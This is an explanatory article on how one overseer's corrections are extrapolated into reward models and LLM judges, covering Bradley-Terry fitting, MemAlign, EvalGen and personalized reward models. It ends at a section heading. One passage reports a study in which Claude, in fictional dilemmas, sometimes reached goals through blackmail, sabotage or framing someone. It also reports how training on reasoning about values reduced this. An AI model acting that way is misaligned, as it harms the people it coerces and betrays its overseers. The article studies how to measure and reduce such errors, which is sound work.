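# Extrapolating one overseer's corrections into a reward model for new situations

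## How one person's corrections become a reward model

A reward model is a learned function that predicts, as a number, how much a person or group would approve of an AI system's output, such as a reply to a customer. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, and no human reviewer can keep up with the text a training run produces. The approvals a model learns from usually come from many annotators, but they can also come from one overseer, such as an editor or the head of a support desk. The overseer's verdicts then define what the system should count as good.

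One person can correct only a limited number of situations. The reward model has to extrapolate from those corrections to score situations unlike any the overseer saw, and it carries over the overseer's tastes and mistakes. Some of these may fade and others may grow. There is little direct evidence on this because few experiments follow a single human overseer. Most use simulated users, AI judges or verdicts that researchers inserted by hand.

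### Corrections, judges and policies

A correction is any signal from the overseer about an output: a pass or fail, a choice between two outputs, an edit, or a written critique. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) divides feedback into seven classes, but the four types here cover most of the feedback an overseer gives a language model.

Corrections differ in how much information they give the developer. A pass or fail judges one output. A choice between two outputs shows which one the person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes without revealing which preference is stronger. An edit contains more information. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can read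 a single edit as a preference for the edited text over the original, as a model answer to imitate, or as a cost measured by how much text the person changed. These readings can conflict. Someone in a hurry may fix the worst sentence and leave the rest mediocre, in which case the edit is still good evidence of a preference but the edited text is a poor model to imitate. A written critique can state the reason for a verdict, which the developer has to guess from the other kinds of correction.

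Only a system that can process language can use a critique. One such system is a judge, a language model that gives verdicts on outputs and is steered by instructions, examples or training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a basic recipe in which the developer prompts a language model with a question, two answers and directions on how to judge them. If the developer then uses the verdicts as a training signal, the judge serves as a reward model.

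The policy is the model that produces the outputs. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which a person observes what the policy does and gives feedback, the feedback updates the reward model, and training pushes the policy towards higher scores. A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score.

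### What the Bradley-Terry formula fixes

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Write r(a) for the score of output a. Then

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ converts any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. To build the scorer, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. This penalty is close to zero when the chosen output scores much higher than the rejected one, and it grows roughly linearly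 with the gap when the rejected output scores higher.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3.2 on its own does not mean that a reply is acceptable. Pass-or-fail verdicts can supply a zero point if the developer fits P(approve) = σ(r(a)) instead. Kaufmann and colleagues note that with one verdict per pair, an unconstrained fit could in principle push the gaps between scores towards infinity. The smoothness of the network and any restraint imposed by the training setup keep the gaps finite, so their sizes partly reflect those settings.

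The formula also can't rank two groups of items against each other if nobody ever compared items across them. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) says "there is no basis for ranking" one group against the other in that case. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. A reward model trained on it will still score both a poem and a program, but the difference between those scores isn't based on any verdict.

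Reward-model training normally compares answers to the same prompt, so the data don't directly link answers to different prompts. The network links them because it scores every answer with the same weights, which gives outputs with similar features similar scores. Extrapolating from one overseer's corrections depends on this link, which the overseer did not create.

Giving each output a single score also limits which preferences the model can represent. Twenty outputs form 190 pairs, and Bradley-Terry can describe all 190 probabilities with 19 free numbers only by assuming a consistent order. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of an overseer who prefers brief replies to thorough ones, thorough ones to friendly ones, and friendly ones to brief ones.

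### Twenty replies and four rejections

Suppose an overseer reviews 20 customer-support replies and rejects four. All four are curt, and all four are about refunds. The 16 approved replies are all warm, and they deal with deliveries, passwords and invoices. Here are three rules the overseer might have in mind:

| Rule | Verdicts matched | A warm reply about a refund | A curt reply about a delivery |
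|---|---|---|---|
| Reject curt replies | 20 of 20 | approve | reject |
| Reject replies about refunds | 20 of 20 | reject | approve |
| Reject replies that are both | 20 of 20 | approve | approve |

A fourth rule, rejecting anything that is either curt or about refunds, fits just as well. All of these rules are plausible. The overseer may dislike curtness anywhere. The refund replies may have promised money that the company doesn't owe, and their tone may have been irrelevant. Or curtness may be fine for a password reset but unkind to someone who has lost money.

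The same ambiguity shows up in the scores. If a reply loses c points for being curt and f points for being about a refund, each rejected reply scores c + f below each approved one, and the verdicts constrain only that sum. Setting c = 4 and f = 0, c = 0 and f = 4, or both to 2 gives the approved reply a 98% chance of winning in every pairing with a rejected one. But the probability that a warm delivery reply beats a warm refund reply is 50% with the first setting, 98% with the second and 88% with the third. A learner that penalizes large squared weights, as many do, will pick the even split because 2² + 2² is smaller than 4². It will then mark down every warm refund reply because of that penalty, even though the verdicts fit f = 0 equally well.

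*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data of the same kind. The usual safeguard of testing on held-out examples doesn't help here, because another 200 replies that are all either curt and about refunds or warm and about something else would leave the rules tied. One verdict on a warm refund reply would eliminate at least one rule.

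*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference attribution" for the underlying difficulty of working out why a person picked one answer when the choice alone doesn't reveal the reason. The paper also reports that often only 5 to 15 pairs are available for one user, which is not many for deciding between reasons that explain a choice equally well.

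### Slips, mistakes and tastes

So far we have assumed that the overseer is always right. Real overseers are sometimes wrong, and it helps to distinguish the ways their verdicts can differ from what a careful colleague would decide.

A random error is a slip that the overseer would not repeat on a similar case, such as approving a rude reply at the end of a long day. A systematic error is a mistake that the overseer makes consistently on one kind of case. For example, if the company gives refunds for 30 days but the overseer believes the limit is 14, the overseer will reject every correct promise of a refund on day 20. An idiosyncrasy is a stable taste that other competent people do not share, such as a strong dislike of exclamation marks, whether or not it is a mistake. The last two categories overlap, since a misconception about refund limits that only this overseer holds is both.

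Showing the overseer the same reply a month later will expose many random errors. Finding a systematic error requires an outside standard, in this case the company's actual refund policy. Comparing the overseer's verdicts with colleagues' verdicts on the same replies reveals idiosyncrasies.

Bradley-Terry fitting treats these departures very differently. The formula allows for some inconsistency, so random errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. For example, if the overseer would pick the better of two replies 88% of the time, the score gap is 2. If a tenth of the verdicts flip at random, the fitted gap shrinks to about 1.4, and the better reply still scores higher. This assumes many verdicts, however. If there are only four rejections in total, one mistaken rejection makes up a quarter of the evidence about what the overseer dislikes.

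A consistent leaning doesn't cause this blur. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce a set of preferences exactly if and only if the log odds of the choices sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. A consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats meets that condition, so the fit absorbs it into the reward with no sign of a problem. Suppose a thorough reply should score 0.5 higher than a concise one, but the overseer's leaning adds 1 to the concise reply's score. The overseer will then choose the concise reply 62% of the time, and the reward model will be right to predict it. Accuracy at predicting the overseer therefore can't distinguish a respected taste from a copied mistake. The overseer presumably wants the reward model to reproduce the dislike of exclamation marks, but doesn't want it to reproduce the 14-day limit.

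Amplification means that an error is more frequent or stronger in new situations than in the overseer's own verdicts. To measure the change in frequency, an evaluator chooses one error in advance, such as rejecting a refund reply that company policy supports, and compares the overseer's error rate with the reward model's rate on new cases. If the overseer wrongly rejects 2 of 50 such replies and the reward model wrongly rejects 45 of 50, the rate has risen from 4% to 90%, an amplification of 22.5 times. A ratio below 1 means the error became less frequent. If the overseer never commits the error, the ratio is undefined, and the evaluator has to use the difference between the rates instead.

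Strength has to be measured separately, by taking pairs of replies that differ only in the feature at issue and checking whether the gap between their scores is larger than the overseer's own choices imply. In both measurements, the overseer should ideally judge the new cases too, because otherwise a batch of harder cases could be mistaken for amplification.

A reward model can generalize to new situations or to new users, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intra-user generalization, which covers new prompts and answers for people who supplied training data, from inter-user generalization, which extends to people who supplied none. A model that learns features shared across many people may learn from a handful of choices that a new user hates exclamation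 marks, and still have no grounds for predicting that person's verdicts on refunds. Even the intra-user test is milder than extrapolation, because the paper defines the new prompts as coming from the same distribution as the old ones. In the refund example, the test would use more warm replies about deliveries.

### Where an error can change size

Between the overseer's verdict and the policy's eventual behavior, an error passes through four stages, and it can grow or shrink at each.

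1. The rule inferred from a few cases. If the learner settles on the refund rule, an objection to four replies becomes an objection to a subject.
2. The pretrained model's habits, which fill the gaps. A reward model usually starts out as a language model that has already absorbed a great deal of text, and its existing associations influence whether an exchange or a cancellation counts as something like a refund. Its values carry over too, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found even with identical preference data.
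3. Optimization against the score. Training and best-of-n both favor outputs because they score high, and some outputs score high because the reward model is wrong about them. An error that affects one ordinary reply in a thousand can affect a much larger share of the winners.
4. The policy's own generalization. Training changes the policy's weights, and the policy then uses those weights everywhere, including on tasks where the reward model never scored anything. A policy that learned to steer away from refunds in support chats might do the same when a user wants help with a complaint letter. It might also learn something narrower than the reward model's rule, in which case the error shrinks.

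A developer who looks only at the finished policy sees the combined effect of the stages and can't tell which one to repair. Scoring fresh replies with the reward model, before any optimization, isolates the first two stages. Refitting the same verdicts on a different pretrained model helps separate those two. Comparing the policy's ordinary outputs with those chosen by best-of-n shows the effect of selection. Testing the trained policy on tasks outside the scored set shows the effect of the fourth stage.

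The first two stages are hard to separate in a judge that works from written instructions, because there is no fitting step. The language model infers the overseer's rule from the critiques in its prompt, using whatever tendencies it already has.

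## An AI judge built from one expert's written critiques

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, has a feature called Query Assistant that turns plain-English questions into queries in Honeycomb's own query language. Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up similar evaluations, built a judge to assess whether those queries were good. He describes it in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide on hamel.dev. The corrections all came from Honeycomb's domain expert, Phillip Carter, so this is a rare documented case of a judge with a single human overseer. However, the guide is Husain's account of his own project, not an experiment.

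### Carter's critiques in the prompt

Husain calls his method critique shadowing. The expert passes or fails an output and writes a critique explaining why, in enough detail that a new employee could follow it. The developer then puts some of these critiques into the judge's prompt as worked examples. Honeycomb's prompt had three examples, after a description of the query language and some guidelines. Each example included the user's question, the generated query, Carter's critique and his verdict. The judge had to write its own critique of a new query before giving a verdict.

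In one of the examples, a user asked for a count "per hour" and the query covered 3,600 seconds. Carter failed it because one hour of data can't show an hourly pattern, and wrote that "per hour" calls for at least 36,000 seconds, or ten hours. That threshold is his own, and another analyst might insist on 24 hours or accept three. Carter also doesn't say what the judge should do when a user asks for a count per minute or per day. The language model could agree with his verdict and still require ten of whatever unit the user named, require 36,000 seconds every time, or treat the critique as relevant only to hours.

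Husain sent Carter a spreadsheet of the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own, and Husain used them to edit the prompt by hand. After three rounds, the judge and Carter agreed more than 90% of the time. About half the queries in the set were failures, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with Carter only about half the time. If only 5% had been failures, that judge would have agreed with him 95% of the time. When one verdict is much more common than the other, Husain recommends separately measuring what share of the judge's rejections the expert agrees with and what share of the expert's rejections the judge catches.

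Carter's standards also changed during the process. He said that reading the judge's critiques made him realize "I wasn't being consistent about how I judged certain edge cases." Husain has seen this happen repeatedly and considers it a benefit, which it probably is. But it makes the agreement rate harder to interpret, because Carter could see the judge's reasoning when he wrote his own verdicts. The rise in agreement may come partly from Carter moving towards the judge, as well as from the judge moving towards him. Asking him to grade a fresh batch without seeing the judge's critiques would help separate the two effects.

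### One expert on purpose

Husain recommends finding one "principal domain expert", or at most two, for several reasons. People in an organization disagree about what a good output is, and a single expert keeps the verdicts consistent. While reviewing outputs, the expert discovers expectations they couldn't have listed in advance. An expert who has shaped the judge is also more likely to approve of the product. Husain warns against convenient stand-ins, such as the developer or the developer's boss. If a company has to rely on its leadership, he advises checking their assumptions against feedback from real users.

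These reasons support consistency more than correctness. The expert's idiosyncrasies become part of the standard by design, and there are no colleagues' verdicts to identify them by. If the judge copied a mistake from the expert, a high agreement rate between them wouldn't reveal it.

A 90% agreement rate is also weaker evidence than it seems. Husain suggests starting with about 30 examples. If a judge agrees with the expert on 27 out of 30, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 73% to 98%. That range applies only to queries drawn from the same pool, so it gives no estimate for a new kind of query. If Honeycomb later let users ask for alerts as well as counts, alerts made up 5% of requests, and the judge got every one of them wrong, overall agreement would drop by less than five points. Husain advises measuring error only on unseen data, breaking failure rates down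 by kind of case, and repeating the expert's review whenever something material changes. One person's examples couldn't cover a chatbot that promises to do anything, and he reports that the method fails when the AI's job is that broad.

### MemAlign: rules for every case, examples for similar ones

Husain edited his prompt by hand. MemAlign, a method from the data company Databricks, automates that work. The judge's weights stay as they are, and the method changes only the text that the judge reads. Databricks' *MemAlign* and the documentation in MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* describe the process:

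1. An expert reviews a batch of outputs and comments on them in plain language.
2. A language model distills the comments into general guidelines, which MemAlign appends to the judge's instructions.
3. MemAlign stores individual cases too, especially those the judge got wrong, together with the expert's feedback.
4. When a new output arrives, the judge receives all of the guidelines but only the stored cases that most resemble the new one, five by default. A separate model measures the resemblance by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists.

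A developer can read the guidelines and, if the expert changes their mind about a correction, remove whatever came from it. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* lists MemAlign as the toolkit's default way of fitting a judge to human corrections and recommends at least ten corrected examples.

Distilling a comment into a guideline makes it affect everything the judge will ever score, whereas a stored example affects a new case only if it ranks among the five nearest. One guideline Databricks published is "Always prefer certified views over raw tables." A certified view is a version of the company's data that someone has checked and approved, while raw tables hold the records as they came in. The same post describes an expert who rejected a query for quarterly revenue by customer segment, partly because it used raw tables. That complaint is sensible for a revenue report, but the word "always" extends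 the guideline to cases the expert never considered, such as when an engineer asks why a certified view disagrees with the table behind it, or when someone wants to look for duplicate records in the table itself. The right query in those cases has to read the raw table, but under the guideline the judge should mark it down. The stored examples might not help either, since the nearest ones could well be revenue queries that the expert rejected for using raw tables.

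The distilling step is designed to produce broad rules. Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, built judges with a similar memory, and their prompt requires a principle "general enough to guide future judgments on similar cases". One of the judges' tasks was to decide whether a model had refused to answer. In one case, a model declined to give instructions for a smear campaign but explained how such campaigns work, and an expert wrote that this should not count as a refusal. The system turned the remark into a rule that doesn't mention smear campaigns. Under this rule, a response is valid if the model declines to give specific instructions and then offers general education, risk analysis or defensive advice. The rule would also count it as a valid response if a patient asked how to take a particular medicine and the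 model declined to say but gave general facts about medicines. The system does check each new rule for conflicts with the existing ones, and when an expert wrote only "hard to say" about a case, it filed the case as borderline and made no rule.

Overseers often know how broadly they want a correction to apply, but the correction alone may not show this to a system, which then has to guess. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of AI evaluators correct a language model's scores for things like résumés and essays. Each correction rewrote the scoring prompt, and the system then re-scored every record. One participant wanted a local fix but saw everything change. Another intended a general correction, but it affected very few candidates.

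### How well the rules and examples work

Databricks ran its own evaluation of MemAlign on datasets covering five kinds of judgment, including factual correctness, safety and choices between two answers. It set aside 50 examples from each dataset for training and tested on the rest, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge improved after only 2 to 10 examples, especially on answer correctness and on fine-grained criteria such as the use of humor. It often passed 90% accuracy on the examples it had learned from, partly because the most similar case in its memory was the example itself. On held-out examples, MemAlign beat rival methods on answer correctness and roughly tied with them elsewhere. Those examples came from the same datasets as the training ones, so the result supports using MemAlign on similar cases but doesn't test it on new kinds. The labels came from benchmark datasets and,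 in one case, from medical experts at a health company, so the test doesn't follow a single overseer.

A second test at Databricks addresses the problem of overly broad guidelines more directly. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues had nine judges score machine-learning notebooks written by an AI tool. Each judge scored one aspect, such as the handling of missing data, from 1 to 3. Human experts graded 50 notebooks and added short justifications. The researchers fitted the judges on three quarters of the notebooks at a time and tested them on the remaining quarter. With both guidelines and stored examples, three of the nine judges improved by a statistically significant amount. The average error on missing data, for instance, fell from 0.474 points to 0.053.

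Then they removed the stored examples and left only the guidelines. The judge for missing data no longer improved. The judge for MLflow logging (whether a notebook keeps a proper record of its experiments) had been nearly perfect before anyone corrected it, but with guidelines alone its average error rose from 0.062 to 0.396. The researchers had expected the opposite, since 50 notebooks seemed too few to supply examples that closely resembled a new one. They conclude that guidelines without examples to anchor them add noise to judgments that were already sound. Overreach would explain that, but vague or badly worded guidelines could do the same damage. The result shows that writing down an expert's reasons can make a judge worse on a question it used to get right, even for familiar kinds of cases.

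One aspect, how well the notebook explored its data, got slightly worse even with the full method, though the change was within the margin of error. The human graders also disagreed most on this aspect. This somewhat supports Husain's preference for one expert.

Corrections can also reduce one kind of mistake while increasing another. Cui and colleagues used 50 pieces of expert feedback to correct a judge that looked for answers breaking the content rules, then tested it on 249 held-out answers that three legal experts had labeled by majority vote. The share of violations it caught rose from 59% to 82%. Based on their published rates, the test contained 22 violations, and the judge caught 13 before the feedback and 18 after, while its false alarms rose from 5 to 7. The judge did catch more violations, but only five more, and it became more likely to flag answers overall.

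### A nurse's labels

A correction can also change how the judge uses its labels. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human evaluators on 29 tasks. In one, a medical safety task, the evaluator was a professional nurse. The nurse labeled many cases "not medical", whereas the three models tended to choose "non-serious" and agreed with the nurse on only 5% to 11% of cases.

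The researchers left the models alone and learned a translation from the models' labels to the human ones. They write each label as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the category. Stacking the model's labels into a matrix Z and the human's into a matrix Y, they compute

W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY,

where λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula looks more elaborate than what it does. Because every row of Z contains a single 1, each entry of W is almost exactly a proportion: of the cases that the model called "non-serious", the share that the nurse called "not medical". For a new case the method takes the model's label and outputs whichever human label has the highest share. In effect it is a lookup table with one line for each label the model can give.

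This explains why so few corrections were enough. Only a handful of lines need to be filled in, and the researchers got most of the benefit from one or two examples per category. After the translation, agreement rose to between 68% and 80%, depending on the model.

Once the table changes "non-serious" to "not medical", it does so for every case, including any that the nurse would have called non-serious. The method doesn't use the text again, so it can't tell these cases apart. With one example per category, a single unusual case could relabel everything in its category. And if most of the nurse's labels were "not medical", a judge that always gave that answer would also have scored well. High agreement here shows that the researchers fixed a mismatch of terms, but it is much weaker evidence that the corrected judge can tell cases apart the way the nurse does.

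The same researchers put examples of human judgments in the prompt, one for each label, but average agreement rose by only about 1% for two models and fell by about 1% for the third. Carter's examples seem to have helped far more, but they came with critiques, and Husain revised the prompt around them over three rounds.

### Verdicts that the overseer has not formed yet

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt that the overseer's standard exists before the judge tries to learn it, as everything so far has assumed. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs, writes several possible checks for each criterion, and asks the user to grade some outputs as good or bad. It then keeps the checks that agree best with the grades. They recruited nine practitioners who had built products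 with language models, and each thought aloud while using the tool for up to 40 minutes. The supplied task was to judge how well a model had picked out well-known people and organizations from 100 tweets.

The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria as they graded. The researchers call this criteria drift and describe two forms of it. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another, unsure whether a name taken from a hashtag should count, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

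Even a criterion with settled wording could mean different things to different people. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the model should ignore anything written as a hashtag, so #Nike should produce nothing. Another wanted the model to extract Nike and drop the symbol. Both got the same code, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades.

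One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The grading would look consistent to a developer, but the judge would learn a standard that the participant had already started to give up.

Nine people is a small sample, and most of them were grading a task that somebody else had chosen. An expert like Carter, who knows the product well, presumably starts with firmer views. Shankar and colleagues nonetheless doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because participants changed them in response to the model's outputs, and new outputs would prompt more changes. They compare this to how a court keeps refining its standards as new cases come in.

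A larger study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), measured how much experts' judgments vary in their own field. Zhang, Wang and Chen asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, and included one identical idea in both rounds without telling the participants. The two ratings of that idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They calculated that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that the person's view had changed. Participants gave originality, feasibility and other qualities about the same weight in both rounds.

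Zhang and colleagues also fitted an AI evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The apparent improvement from its choices disappeared when they corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. Some of that change may not be drift. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by only 0.44 points, which could be chance, so much of the change looks like random error. With only two ratings per person, it isn't possible to tell a mistaken rating from a change of mind.

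If the EvalGen participants are typical, though, an overseer doesn't form some verdicts on new kinds of case until they see one, so critiques written beforehand can't contain those verdicts. A judge that scores such a case supplies a standard the overseer hasn't formed yet. Checking its score requires showing the case to the overseer, who may form a view only then, and the judge's critique may influence that view if it is on the screen.

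### Do reasons carry further than verdicts?

A written critique takes the overseer more time than a pass or fail. The extra time would be worthwhile if reasons helped a judge with unfamiliar cases, since many different rules can fit the same bare verdicts. Databricks compared the two on one of its datasets, in which the judge had to decide whether an answer interpreted industry jargon correctly. With five or fewer examples, written feedback worked slightly better than labels. The gap narrowed with more examples, and the company suggests that labels alone could be enough for a team that has plenty of them. The test cases again resembled the training cases, so the comparison doesn't show whether written feedback helps more than labels on unfamiliar cases.

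Better evidence on unfamiliar cases comes from a study of how a model acts rather than how it judges. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The initial version misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also tended to include the assistant's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

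Their most striking result came from training on examples quite unlike the test. Each example showed a user facing an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving thoughtful advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these examples did as well on the test as one trained on a dataset about 28 times larger that closely imitated the test, and it did better on a broader assessment of misconduct. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior went back up to 19%. The quality of the reasoning seems to matter a great deal, although the rewriting may have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it.

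That training differed greatly from prompting a judge with one expert's critiques. It changed the model's weights, using thousands of examples that an AI wrote from a long statement of principles. A few dozen remarks from one person in a judge's prompt provide much less information.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, come closer, because they trained judges and tested them on benchmarks that differed from the training data. Their data contained choices between two answers, each with an annotator's explanation of a sentence or two. During training, one copy of the model was given the explanation, and a second copy without it was trained to match the first copy's word-by-word predictions. On subjective categories such as helpfulness in chat, these judges scored 2 to 9 percentage points higher than judges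 trained only on whether their final verdicts were correct. On mathematics they did no better overall and sometimes worse, which makes sense if the hard part of a subjective verdict is knowing which criterion should decide it.

The explanations also caused a problem, because at some points they made the first copy nearly certain of one particular word. The phrase "difficult to read", for example, made it almost sure to name readability as the criterion. Hong and colleagues interpret this as encouraging memorization of the annotator's wording, and results on the unfamiliar benchmarks improved when they left out the words where the explanation narrowed the predictions most. The training methods differed in more than the use of explanations, so the whole gain can't be attributed to them. The explanations also came from many annotators, whose different phrasings may keep a judge from latching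 on to any one of them, a protection that a single overseer who always complains about "tone" wouldn't provide.

All of this depends on the judge following the reasons it is given, which it sometimes fails to do. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 medical conversations by reversing the meaning of the written criterion while keeping the conversation and the answer the same. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict every time, but Google's Gemma did so in only 16.8% of the pairs and Meta's Llama in 32.2%. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been poor reversals despite a manual check, but that is unlikely to explain most of the missing reversals in the verdicts. Developers can run the same test on a judge like Carter's by changing his threshold for "per hour" from ten hours to one, leaving the queries as they are, and counting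 how many verdicts change.

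## Reward models fitted to one user from a few comparisons

A judge doesn't always follow the corrections in its prompt, so some developers use a person's corrections to adjust a reward model's weights instead. One person's corrections are far too few for ordinary reward-model training, which can use tens of thousands of comparisons. Personal reward models are therefore trained mostly on other people's choices, and the new user's choices adjust only a small part of the model. Ten or thirty choices can then be enough, but this approach limits which of the user's tastes the model can represent.

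### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto and colleagues built a simple version called the reward-feature model. It scores answer y to prompt x for user u as

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

The function φ, which is the same for every user, converts an answer into a list of numbers called features. The list w_u holds user u's weight for each feature, which is positive if the user likes the feature and negative if the user dislikes it. The answer's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

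The developer first collects choices from many people, records who made each one, and fits φ and everyone's weights together. Nobody names the features, which can be anything that helps explain why people choose differently. When a new user arrives, the developer freezes φ and fits only w_u to that user's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the score is a weighted sum, this step is ordinary logistic regression, which a computer can solve reliably.

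The researchers tested the design on simulated users. They computed 13 properties of each answer, such as its length and the number of adverbs, and made each simulated user either like or dislike each property, which allows 8,192 possible users. Given ten choices from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted around 70% of that user's choices on held-out pairs. It adapted well with 30 choices, and more helped only slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given ten choices in a prompt, did no better than chance. Both models are now old, and real people rarely choose answers by the number of adverbs.

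Ten choices can't determine 32 weights, because many sets of weights fit the choices equally well. The fitting procedure produces just one of those sets, as it did with curtness and refunds in the example of the twenty replies.

The record of who made each choice turned out to be essential. The researchers also took features from a reward model trained without that record and fitted personal weights to them, but this did about as well as no personalization. They also derived a bound on the error for new users. If m people each make n choices, its main term is proportional to

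√((A/n + B) / m),

where A measures how much the model's loss varies within one person's choices and B measures how much the average loss varies between people. More choices per person reduce A/n but leave B untouched, and only more people reduce B/m. For a fixed budget of choices, the bound is smallest when every choice comes from a newly sampled person.

### A taste that the features leave out

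Suppose φ has two features, warmth and detail, each either 0 or 1. An overseer likes both (+1 each) but dislikes exclamation marks (−3), which φ has no feature for. In the support replies the overseer corrects, every warm reply contains an exclamation mark and no cool reply does. A warm reply therefore scores 2 points lower than an equally detailed cool one (1 − 3 = −2), and the overseer chooses the warm one 12% of the time. The model can match this rate exactly by giving warmth a weight of −2.

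The company then uses the model to score condolence messages to the families of customers who have died. Nobody puts exclamation marks in these.

| Comparison between equally detailed messages | Overseer picks the warm one | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Support replies, where warm ones have exclamation marks | 12% | 12% |
| Condolence messages, with no exclamation marks | 73% | 12% |

The model predicts the overseer's preferences perfectly on support replies but reverses them on condolence messages. It has no feature for exclamation marks, so it represents the overseer's dislike of them as a weight of −2 on warmth, the nearest feature it has. More support replies of the same kind would only reduce the model's uncertainty about that weight.

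Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add handwritten features to φ, so this developer could add a count of exclamation marks. The developer would also need the overseer's verdict on a warm reply without an exclamation mark, because the existing corrections can't separate the overseer's reaction to warmth from their reaction to exclamation marks.

This problem is especially likely to affect a user's unusual tastes. The features in φ come from differences among the people in the training data, so a taste that few of them share may not get a feature. The test on simulated users couldn't reveal the problem, because the researchers built the new users' tastes from the same 13 properties as the training users'.

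### Separate models and shared starting weights

A separate reward model for each person avoids the limits of shared features, but it needs much more data from that person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of personalizing reward models and found that separate models were a strong baseline. However, one of its datasets used the five people who had given the most verdicts in a large collection of Reddit post summaries. The best method, which also learned patterns that users shared, beat separate models by up to 6%.

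Meta-learning is designed for users with far fewer choices. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use shared features with personal weights, but they also train the weights from which every new user starts. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, works as follows:

1. For each person in the training data, set aside 10% of their choices for adaptation and keep 90% for checking.
2. Start from the shared weights w₀ and adjust them slightly to fit the 10%.
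3. Check the adjusted weights on the other 90%.
4. Change w₀ and the features so that the adjusted weights would have done better, giving extra importance to the people whom the model predicts worst.

For a new user, the developer repeats only the adjustment, w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀), where w₀ is the starting weights, L is the error on the user's choices and α is the step size. A single step keeps the user's weights, w_u, fairly close to w₀, so the model may underestimate the strength of an unusual preference.

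Cai and colleagues tested this on real people's choices. In the PRISM dataset, people from many countries rated chatbot conversations, often about values or controversial subjects. The researchers had about six dialogues per person and adapted the model on half of them. The personalized model's accuracy on people it hadn't trained on was 64.9%, compared with 64.2% for a non-personal model built on the same pretrained reward model. On the Reddit summaries, with 50 choices per new user, the accuracies were 69.0% and 67.8%. Using a newer pretrained model raised the personalized model's accuracy to 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on the Reddit summaries.

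The shared starting point matters, because when the researchers fitted each person's weights independently, accuracy on new PRISM users was 63.1%, lower than with no personalization. Giving extra importance to badly predicted people contributed much less, about 0.4 points. One reason may be that people can be hard to predict because they have unusual tastes or give inconsistent verdicts, and the training error doesn't distinguish between the two.

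Even with the full method, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM users was only 37.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of that is chance, because each person had few test dialogues and the researchers selected the worst tenth after seeing the results. But a developer with one overseer can't rely on average accuracy across hundreds of users.

### Personas written from a few choices

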